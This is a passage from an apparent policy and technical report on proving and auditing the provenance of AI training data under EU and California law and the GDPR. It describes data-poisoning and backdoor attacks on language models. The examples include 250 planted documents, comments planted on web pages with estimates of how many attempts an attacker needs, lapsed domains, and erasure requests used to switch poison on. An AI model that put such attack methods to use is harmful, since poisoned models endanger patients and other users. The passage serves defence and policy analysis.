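The hospitals' question is harder because they cannot list every record they have not approved. The developer has to prove that each record in the committed set came from an approved source, and that no update used anything outside that set. To allow this, each source could sign the root of a Merkle tree of its own records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a suitable system, ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that a committed model resulted from committed data, and auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and receive answers with proofs. Here the auditor would ask how many records belong to none of the three trees, and the answer should be zero. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly uses provenance to establish which datasets were eligible and proofs to show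 which batches the developer used.

For this small job, a zero-knowledge proof is practical. At 249 seconds per record, proving one pass through 20,000 records would take about 58 days on one GPU. The developer can prove the steps separately after training, so 64 GPUs could finish in a day, plus the time for commitments. Rerunning a random 1% of the updates would take less computation but give much weaker assurance. If 50 updates had each used one unapproved record, this check would miss them all about 60% of the time. Secure hardware would cover every update with little extra computation, but the hospitals would have to trust the hardware and whoever houses it. For pretraining, secure hardware is the only one of these methods that could plausibly cover every update, although nobody has yet shown this across thousands of GPUs.

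Even a perfect proof of the fine-tuning would not cover the base model, so the proof would still be valid if the pretraining data included patient records leaked onto the web. The hospitals would also need to know that the model they use is the one in the proof. If they have its files, they can compare hashes. If they can only send it questions, they need evidence that each answer came from that model. Producing such evidence now takes much less computation than it used to. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves the output of a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens a second on one GPU.

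None of these methods would detect the 20 wrong doses that the contractor's worker wrote, because the doses came from an approved source and the developer trained the model on them as declared. The developer could also prove that the hidden records pass some test, for example that no dose exceeds the maximum in a standard reference work. Such a proof would rule out only the errors that the test checks for, so this one would miss a dose that is dangerous only for a certain kind of patient.

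### Inspecting the data on the developer's premises

Somebody who knows about medicines has to look at the records to find the wrong doses. The developer could let a vetted auditor do this on its premises, with no copies leaving the building. Choi and colleagues briefly suggest something similar for checking transcripts. The verifier would receive only hashes in advance, and the developer would supply the data and parameters on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that is not connected to any network.

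The auditor would first check the data against the root published before training. The auditor could then re-run parts of the training or check an attestation report for evidence that the developer had used this data. After that, the auditor could make checks that no proof covers, such as reading everything one worker wrote or asking the contractor about an odd pattern. Two pharmacists who each read one record a minute could read all 20,000 records in about a month. Pretraining data would be far too large to read this way.

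If an auditor read the dataset directly, confidentiality would depend on people and procedures instead of mathematics. An auditor can remember a trade secret or a patient's name, so the developer and auditor would have to agree in advance on what the report may contain. The developer would want to examine any software the auditor brings in, and the auditor would need to be sure that the developer's search tools don't leave anything out. Patients might reasonably object to another stranger, even a vetted one, reading their records.

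The hospitals would see only the auditor's conclusions. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, the hospitals would be trusting a company with an interest in pleasing the developer instead of trusting the developer itself. They could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor themselves, or by asking a second one to repeat part of the work. A developer can still refuse to give any auditor access, unless a contract or a regulator can compel it.

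## Disclosure laws and trade secrets

The two main disclosure laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Act also requires them to keep more detailed records for the authorities. Neither law entitles a hospital to send an auditor to inspect a developer's training data. Lawmakers intended the public summaries mainly for copyright holders and consumers, so any help they give in finding tampering is incidental.

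### Four duties in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems (including AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices) and general-purpose models (such as the language models behind chatbots). Four of the Act's duties could help protect against tampering.

| Duty | Applies to | Who can see the result | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | High-risk systems | Authorities, through the documentation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
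| Protection against data poisoning (Article 15) | High-risk systems | Authorities, through the documentation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 53) | Both | Authorities, and in shorter form companies that build on a general-purpose model | As above for high-risk systems, 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Public summary of training data (Article 53) | General-purpose models | Everyone | 2 August 2025 |

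An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk AI to 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that recommends medicine doses would probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date.

Under Article 10, the developer of a high-risk system must manage how it collects, labels and cleans its data, and consider where the data came from. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The company building the hospital assistant would need to know that a contractor wrote its 1,000 answers, but Article 10 does not expressly require a record of which worker wrote each one.

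Article 15 is the only one of these provisions that mentions poisoning. It requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or any pretrained components. Developers can choose the measures, and the requirement will not apply before December 2027.

The technical documentation must describe the provenance of the datasets and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. National authorities will also have a right to full access to a high-risk system's training data where their work requires it. This is the most useful power in the Act for investigating data poisoning. However, a company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's language model can usually provide only its own fine-tuning data. The model's developer must give that company some information about the type and provenance of the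 pretraining data, but not the data itself.

### The EU's public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers of general-purpose models must fill in, even if they release their models under open licences. The form covers every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model only retrieves.

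| Part of the form | What the developer must state | Possible use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Developer and model | Contact details, model version, EU release date, and any general-purpose model it was built from | Following a backdoor from one model to its descendants |
| 1.3 Overall data | Kinds of data, a size range for each, latest collection date, languages | Ruling out pages written after that date |
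| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the others | Following up a warning about a named dataset |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rights holders, only whether there is any and of what kind; for other data, names only if already public, otherwise a general description | Very little |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Following up a warning about a listed site |
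| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on user data, and from which services | Learning whether account holders could have contributed |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Names of generating models on the market, information about any others | Finding models that learned from a compromised generator |
| 2.6 Other data | A description, for example of data from hired labellers | Learning that contractors took part, but not which |
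| 3 Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, plus optional comments | Very little |

The size ranges are so broad that the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same kind used in training. Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it need not list the domains inside it. The form has no field for hashes, dataset versions or defences against poisoning.

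The Commission says it left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. It requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the licences they signed. That is reasonable for copyright, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whose data its assistant was trained on, because the hospital is not a party to those licences.

OpenAI left out some of what the form does require. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra fills the field for domain names with only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The form asks for a yes or no on licensed data, but OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and ticked that. The only public dataset the summary names is Common Crawl.

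The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly but does not check whether particular works were in the data. It is not yet clear how the office will treat answers as general as OpenAI's.

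The approach of that date seems to have had some effect. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. A summary is due when a model goes on the EU market, and OpenAI had published the model's system card in April, so the summary was apparently about three months late. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

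Blankvoort and colleagues found four labelled summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored each on up to 242 points. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. These scores mostly reflect how well a developer completed the form. Bria AI got 95% for usefulness, but its model was trained only on licensed data, and the form requires hardly any detail about such data. Someone investigating tampering would learn almost nothing from Bria's summary about where the data came from.

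### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has applied to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially modified them in 2022 or later. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve items. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* deals with the twelve items in five paragraphs, which apply to all of OpenAI's systems.

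| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
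| 5. Any data under copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | It gets some data through partnerships |
| 7. Any personal information | Possibly |
| 8. Any aggregate consumer information | Possibly |
| 9. Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
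| 10. Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. Dates of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Use of synthetic data | Yes |

A collection period from 2018 to the present rules out very little for an investigator, although collection dates ought to be among the most useful items. The period also differs from the one in OpenAI's European summary, which dates the collection of GPT-6 Astra's crawled data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else collected.

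Other companies follow the list more closely without giving much more detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) contrasts OpenAI's short text with a more structured document from Anthropic. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Anthropic explains that personal information enters its data as a by-product of collecting public web pages. Inflection AI answers item by item in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). Under sources and owners, it mentions datasets it commissioned, without saying who wrote them, and datasets distilled from AI output, without saying which models produced them. Goodwin expects other developers to copy the early disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their level of detail may become the norm.

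The state could change that by rejecting a summary as inadequate. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to act under its general law against unfair competition. As of January 2026, the state's attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, shows how little companies disclosed about training data and other matters before these laws had much effect. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and a different group of companies, so it does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and the image company Midjourney tied for last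 at 14.

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block it. The company argued that publishing details of its datasets would destroy valuable trade secrets, violating the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. It also argued that the law was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing the company to speak.

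The trade-secret argument has some legal basis. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government has taken them depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality. Sokhansanj points out that AB 2013 covers models released before it was passed, when developers had more reason to expect confidentiality. But LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific information, such as a recipe, than for a general description. This is a problem for disclosure meant to improve security, because auditors need the specific information that has the strongest legal protection.

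On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the company during the case. (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) implies 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quoted the order on 4 March.) To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win the case. PPC Land (2026) reports that the property claim fell short because xAI had not identified its trade secrets precisely enough. Bernal complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

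The free-speech claim depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test but had not shown that it was likely to. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, because the law lists what a "high-level summary" must include.

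Bernal left room for xAI to show later that such summaries are of little use to consumers. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI can hardly claim that complying would expose its secrets. But the less a summary contains, the harder it is for the state to argue that it helps anyone choose a model.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the company now argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI still hasn't named a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28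 November. Bernal has paused the original case until it does, and the law remains in force. A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger other transparency laws, including any that later lawmakers might write with security in mind.

### Would a summary have exposed 250 documents?

Suppose that somebody had slipped the 250 documents planted by Souly and colleagues into a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or

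420,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000042% of the text.

The poisoned documents would not change any of OpenAI's twelve answers in California or noticeably affect the size range on the EU form. If all the text came from public datasets, the developer would have to name only those larger than 3% of the total, or 300 billion tokens, which is 700,000 times the size of the poison.

The list of domain names would not reveal the documents either. If the attacker had planted them as comments on 250 newspaper pages, the list would show only the newspapers' domains. If the attacker had put them all on one lapsed domain, that domain might make the top 10%, because many sites contribute only a few pages, but nothing would mark it as suspicious among a very large number of harmless names.

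Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California in the appeal, compares AB 2013's summaries to the ingredient list on a food package. The comparison also shows the summaries' limits, because an ingredient list helps people avoid peanuts but does not reveal that somebody contaminated one sack of flour. To recall the right packages after a warning, the manufacturer needs to know which batches contain flour from that sack.

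A more detailed summary could still help with that kind of recall. If investigators found that a dataset or generating model was compromised, they could use the named sources and model dependencies on the EU form to decide which developers to contact first. This works only for sources that developers name, and developers may leave out the private suppliers that Boisvert and colleagues showed could poison an agent's training data.

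### What attackers would gain from full publication

Publishing the whole dataset would let anyone search it, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. Attackers could also see which sites the developer uses and, by comparing the dataset with the original web pages, work out what the filters remove. Revealing the sites and revealing what is filtered out are not equally dangerous.

The figures that Graf and colleagues published for planted comments give a rough idea of the difference. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Anyone can see which pages accept comments, and trying only those reduces the number to

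250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300.

An attacker who also knew the filter well enough to pass it every time would need only

250 ÷ 0.719 ≈ 350.

Knowing the filter makes the attack about 18 times easier in this example, not counting any comments that moderators delete. Knowing that a developer uses Wikipedia or a major newspaper would help much less, because attackers can already guess that. A list of smaller sites might be more useful, since attackers could check it for domains about to expire. If a developer named a small contractor, attackers would know whose staff to approach, although the contractor's workers may already know which company their work is for.

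Security is a good reason to keep filter rules and thresholds out of public documents, but not to withhold them from everyone outside the company.

### Telling auditors more than the public

Under tiered disclosure, people with a greater need and stricter duties of confidentiality receive more information. The public could have the names of large sources, exact collection dates and a Merkle root of the dataset. Deployers could get answers to specific questions, such as whether a model was trained on a particular release of an archive. Vetted auditors and regulators could see the provenance records, the filters and, where necessary, the data itself.

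Parts of this system already exist. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used protected works from a domain missing from the public list. Developers could also tell hospitals and banks on request whether they used data from domains known to contain poison. California's SB 53, a separate law on the safety of advanced AI, lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Sokhansanj describes such provisions as a safety valve that makes a claim like xAI's less likely to succeed. A redacted document helps an investigation only if somebody outside the company can still read what was removed.

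Tiered access also has drawbacks. A regulator that held copies of several developers' filters would be an attractive target for hackers, so it would be safer to inspect the filters on the developers' premises. Even with access, inspectors could not easily find 250 unknown documents. Access would help mostly after a warning, when an inspector could search the full data for a known page or supplier within hours and tell every affected deployer.

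The AI Act's explicit right of full access to training data covers only high-risk systems and starts in December 2027 at the earliest. For general-purpose models, where access would matter most, the AI Office can demand documentation and access to the model, but the Act contains no equally explicit right to inspect the data.

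## Where data-protection law helps and hinders security

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, lets data-protection authorities require a company to show them any personal data they need for an investigation, and lets them enter its premises. The AI Act does not expressly give the AI Office these powers. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased and forbids companies to keep more personal data than they need, and complying with either rule can remove evidence of tampering.

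The GDPR applies only to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. All of a patient's prescription record is personal data. The contractor's 1,000 answers about medicine doses do not concern real patients, so a wrong dose among them is not personal data, although the code identifying the worker who wrote it is. Web crawls mix personal and non-personal data so thoroughly that developers can rarely separate them.

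### Duties that help an investigator

| GDPR duty | Use in an investigation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (Article 5): be able to demonstrate compliance | Gives the company a reason to document what it did | No set format |
| Source of the data (Articles 14 and 15): tell people where data about them came from | Lets one person trace one record | Covers only "available" information |
| Records of processing (Article 30): list purposes, kinds of data, recipients and deadlines for erasure | Shows what kinds of recipient had the data | No field for the source or for cleaning steps |
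| Security (Article 32): protect data in proportion to the risk and test the protection regularly | Covers integrity as well as confidentiality | No specific methods for training data |
| Breaches (Article 33): report them within 72 hours and keep a record of all of them | Produces a dated account of the incident | Covers only personal data |

The definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration, so an intruder who changes a patient's dose from 5 mg to 50 mg has caused one even without copying anything. The company must then tell the authority unless the change is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Adding 250 invented documents that describe no real person is probably not a breach in this sense, though it could do far more damage to the model.

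The duty to disclose sources covers only "available" information, so a company that kept no record of where a document came from has little to disclose. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, also allows a general answer when a company cannot state the origin because it used various sources. Most developers of language models could make that argument.

Regulators expect more documentation from a developer who claims that its model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data-protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) advises them to check whether such a developer has documented its privacy measures for each source of training data, including the relevant web addresses. This documentation would be much more useful for tracing poisoned data than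 the AI Act's public summary, which lists only the largest domains.

### Minimisation and storage limits

Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. This seems to count against detailed provenance records, which might include a worker's code, the time of each entry and the address of a personal web page.

Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for its stated purposes, and security can be one of those purposes. An investigator needs the code that identifies a worker, for example, but not the age and gender that Croissant's example records. The company can also store names separately from the codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation and lists among its security measures. Minimisation therefore excludes some fields but allows most of those an investigator would use.

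Storage limits are a more serious obstacle. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but a company must delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs it. A developer might argue that it needs training data for as long as anyone uses the model, plus the time allowed for lawsuits, because tampering can come to light long after training. That argument is good for a prescription assistant in service for three years. It is weaker for a base model, because models built from it may stay in use indefinitely, and "as long as necessary" could then mean for ever. Keeping millions of private conversations for that long also puts the people in them at risk from any later leak.

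A developer could reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. Hashes, software versions and supplier names contain little or no personal data, so the developer can keep them for the life of the model and any models built from it. It could delete the full text of users' conversations much sooner, though an investigator who arrived after the deletion would know which files went into the model without being able to read them.

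### Searching the data and showing it to auditors

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, including searching training data for poisoned examples. The most likely basis is legitimate interest, which has a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary for that interest. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

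Security easily passes the first step. Under a recital, network and information security counts as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, and the EDPB gives improving threat detection as an example. At the second step, the company must show that no less intrusive method would work. It could cite the experiments by Egler and colleagues, in which reading the data exposed far more maliciously trained models than questioning the models did. The company would still do well to search by computer first and have people read only the flagged records.

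The GDPR prohibits the use of health data, even for a legitimate interest, unless a further exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and, where EU or national law provides for it, the safety of medical devices. Public hospitals also cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks. So a hospital that wanted an auditor to read patients' prescriptions would probably need a specific legal provision or the patients' consent.

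Purpose limitation is another possible objection to an audit, because patients gave the information for their treatment. But if the hospital may lawfully train an assistant on the records, checking them for tampering is part of doing that properly. The GDPR also requires regular security testing. The objection is stronger if the auditor wants to reuse the records, for example to improve its own detection software.

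Independent audits create extra legal work because an auditor who decides what to look for and how is probably a controller, with its own duties towards the people in the data. An auditor who follows the company's instructions is a processor, and a standard type of contract covers the arrangement. Companies therefore have more reason to avoid independent audits, even though these are more credible.

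### EDPS v SRB

The EU's highest court considered this kind of sharing in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. Some of the people who had commented complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

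The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. A personal opinion relates to its author, and showing this does not require analysing its content or effects. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anybody. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting their data could identify them at the time. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) should therefore have told the people who submitted opinions that Deloitte might receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

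The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's, so the reasoning should apply to the GDPR too.

Coded prescription records therefore remain personal data in the hospital's hands but may not be personal data in an auditor's, depending on the records. If only one person in the region takes a certain drug, for example, removing the name does not hide who it is. The hospital should also mention auditors in the notice it gives patients at the start, which takes almost no effort then but is very hard to do for a million people later.

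Because opinions can be personal data, an annotator's judgment about which of two answers is better may be the annotator's personal data, and a comment on a web page may be its writer's. If so, a person who planted poisoned training data in a comment has the same rights over it as any other commenter, including the right to request its erasure.

### Erasing one record from a Merkle tree

Suppose a patient agreed to let a company train its assistant on her prescription, and now withdraws her consent. The company has no other legal basis for keeping the record, so it must normally erase the record and has a month to respond. Her prescription is record 3 in the earlier four-record tree, whose root fixes the contents of the dataset.

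This time the company had added a secret random number, or salt, to her dose before hashing it. (Only her record is salted here, to keep the arithmetic short.) The dose is 5 mg and the salt is 31, so the toy method gives 7 × (5 + 31) = 252, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 97. The other records keep their values of 43, 70 and 86. Taking remainders the same way, the right half of the tree becomes 22, from 3 × 58 + 5 × 86 = 604, and the root becomes 92, from 3 × 91 + 5 × 22 = 383.

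If the company erases the prescription but keeps its hash, 58, in the tree, the root is still 92. An auditor can therefore verify the other three records and confirm that this is the dataset the company committed to before training, but can no longer see what dose the model learned from record 3.

Keeping the salt would preserve one useful check. The law often requires hospitals to keep patients' charts, so the original prescription may still exist. If the hospital could lawfully supply it, the auditor could add 31 to the dose and hash the sum. A result of 58 would show that the company had trained on the correct dose. If an intruder had changed the training copy to 50 mg, the tree would contain 82 instead, and the mismatch would reveal the change.

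**Rebuilding the tree.** The company removes record 3. Record 4 now has no partner and moves up unchanged, so the new root is 24 (the remainder of 3 × 91 + 5 × 86 = 703). Every earlier signature, proof and hardware report still refers to the old root, 92. An investigator who sees only the new tree cannot tell whether the company removed one patient's record or a thousand incriminating ones.

An outside witness could solve this at the time of deletion. Given the values 91, 58 and 86, the witness can calculate both 92 and 24, confirm that the trees differ by exactly one record, and sign a statement saying so. The company can then destroy 58. But customers and auditors may still hold the old root, which also depends on the patient's record, so rebuilding the tree protects her privacy little more than deleting the salt would.

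To restrict use of the prescription, the company moves it to separate storage, where nobody can train on it or browse it. Apart from storing it, the company may use it only with the patient's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. Investigators keep the evidence but have to show that their investigation meets one of these conditions.

The company cannot choose restriction over erasure, because the GDPR gives the right to restriction to the patient. She can use it while the company checks a disputed dose, or if she needs the record for her own legal claim after the assistant harmed her. The company can refuse erasure only under an exception, such as needing the record to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. That exception should cover a live dispute over poisoned doses and let the company refuse a request from the suspected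 poisoner, but it probably does not cover keeping every record in case somebody sues. The AI Act does not help much, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years but does not expressly require them to keep the data.

| What the company does | What an investigator loses | Is the remaining hash personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record, keeps the hash and salt | The dose used in training, unless another copy exists to test | Yes, for the company |
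| Deletes the record and the salt, keeps the hash | The dose, and any way to test another copy | Probably not, if nothing links the entry to the patient |
| Rebuilds the tree | The dose, and the link to earlier proofs unless the old root and a witness's statement survive | No separate hash remains |
| Restricts the record | Free access, but no evidence | Yes, along with the record |

The answers in the last column depend on how easily someone could identify the patient. A person who has both 58 and the salt, 31, can try each plausible dose until 5 mg fits. Without the salt, no one can work out the dose from 58, because a dose of 10 mg with a salt of 26 would give the same value. Real systems use salts too long for anyone to guess.

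EU regulators have been cautious about hashes. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the EDPB's predecessor classed hashing, even with a salt, as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, because someone could still test likely values. The EDPB's draft guidelines on blockchains, published in April 2025, address a similar problem, since blockchain entries are hard to delete. They accept that data left on the chain can become anonymous once the organisation erases all other information that could identify the person. EDPS v SRB supports asking who could realistically link the data to a person, but no EU court has applied that reasoning to a training set's hash tree.

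The notes beside the hash may matter more than the hash itself. If the company records in its log that entry 3 belonged to a named patient who asked for its erasure, the log is personal data whatever happens to the salt. In a dataset of cancer patients, the log would also reveal her illness. It should include the entry's number, the date and the legal reason, but not her name.

For most records, deleting both the text and the salt seems the best compromise. The root still matches, and the investigator loses one record among perhaps millions. This works less well if many people ask for erasure after the same incident, because their records may be the ones that somebody altered.

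### When the model itself contains personal data

Deleting the prescription from the company's files does not change the trained model, which may have memorised it. Whether the GDPR applies to the model depends on whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB rejected the argument that all models are anonymous because they consist only of numbers.

Under its test, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. This must be true for every person in the data, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. An authority may demand less of a model that only a company's staff can access than of one anybody can download. Good results on tests of known attacks are evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

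This standard is hard for a large language model to meet. Average rates of memorisation are low, but a developer would also have to consider a person whose unusual letter appeared eight times in the training data. Developers who want to meet it have a reason to remove duplicates and use differential privacy, which the EDPB recommends considering.

The EDPB then considered what happens after a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains that data and the same company deploys it, the data-protection authority must judge case by case how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the deployment. If a different organisation deploys it, such as a hospital, the authority should ask whether that organisation assessed the model appropriately beforehand, including where the data came from, whether it came from a breach, and whether a court or authority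 had already found an infringement. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use.

The hospital's duty helps security because it gives deployers a legal reason to ask where training data came from, and to record the answer, before they buy. The treatment of anonymous models hinders security, because a hospital that accepts a developer's claim of anonymity has less reason to ask. However, the EDPB warns that merely asserting anonymity is not enough.

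Authorities can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, limit its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that this is proportionate. An erasure order could also destroy evidence of a separate poisoning attack. An authority that suspects both problems could first limit the data's use temporarily so that an investigator can examine the data before it is deleted.

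### Machine unlearning

The sure way to remove a record's influence is to train the model again without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large one. Machine unlearning aims at the same result for much less. A simple method reverses the usual training step. If θ stands for the parameters, x for the record and η for a small step size, then

ordinary training: θ → θ − η × gradient of loss(x),

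unlearning: θ → θ + η × gradient of loss(x).

A training step can make the model better or worse at predicting a record. Too many steps of the second kind also damage what the model learned from other records, so most methods also train on some data that the model should retain.

Tests of these methods as a means of erasure have been discouraging. Weijia Shi and colleagues (2024) applied eight of them to language models with 7 billion parameters that had learned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods stopped the models from reciting the text, but only one avoided serious privacy leaks. With the others, a membership test could still distinguish the supposedly forgotten text from text the model had never seen. The methods also made the models less useful, and they did worse as removal requests accumulated, as they would for a developer who receives erasure requests every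 week.

Unlearning sometimes only hides information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness and found that the models retained an average of 21% of what they should have forgotten. When they compressed the models by storing each parameter in 4 bits, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Rounding the parameters had largely erased the small changes made by unlearning. An authority that tested only the full-size model would have reached the wrong conclusion about the compressed version that people use.

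Unlearning has done no better as a remedy for poisoning. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. They used a generous computing budget and the exact set of poisoned training examples, which an investigator would rarely know. The methods still failed to remove the effects of the poison across several kinds of attack.

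Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2024) found that most methods for removing the effects of manipulated data, including full retraining without the identified examples, worked only when investigators had found most of that data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest why. Their backdoor worked with 250 documents but failed with 100, so an investigator would have to find at least 150 of the 250 to be confident that retraining would remove it.

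Erasure requests can set off an attack. Jimmy Di and colleagues (2022) described an attacker who contributes two sets of examples, one poisoned and one designed to cancel the poison's effect. The trained model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the company to delete the second set, and the poison takes effect. The attack becomes more reliable as unlearning removes more of the second set's influence, and full retraining removes all of it. The experiments used image classifiers. The attacker also needs a legal right to have the examples deleted, which an account holder might have if their conversations enter the training data. A developer should therefore repeat its security tests after granting a batch of erasure requests.

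One older approach does guarantee removal. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2019) proposed dividing the data among separate models, as in the voting defence against poisoning, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them. Like that defence, this approach suits small classifiers better than large language models. It also works only if the developer has kept track of which records each model was trained on.

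### The privacy cost of open data

Publishing a dataset lets outsiders look for poisoned data, but it also makes personal data in it nearly impossible to erase. CommonPool, released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages that Common Crawl collected between 2014 and 2022. Rachel Hong and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1% of it and found thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates. They also found more than 800 CVs and cover letters belonging to people whose existence they confirmed online. Some of these documents disclosed disabilities or the results of background checks.

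If the rest of the dataset resembles the sample, it contains roughly

800 ÷ 0.001 = 800,000

such job applications. CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimated that the software had missed about 102 million.

A person who finds her passport in CommonPool can ask the website hosting the picture to take it down and ask the dataset's makers to remove the link. Neither step affects copies already downloaded or models already trained on them. *MIT Technology Review* reported that users had downloaded the dataset more than two million times in two years.

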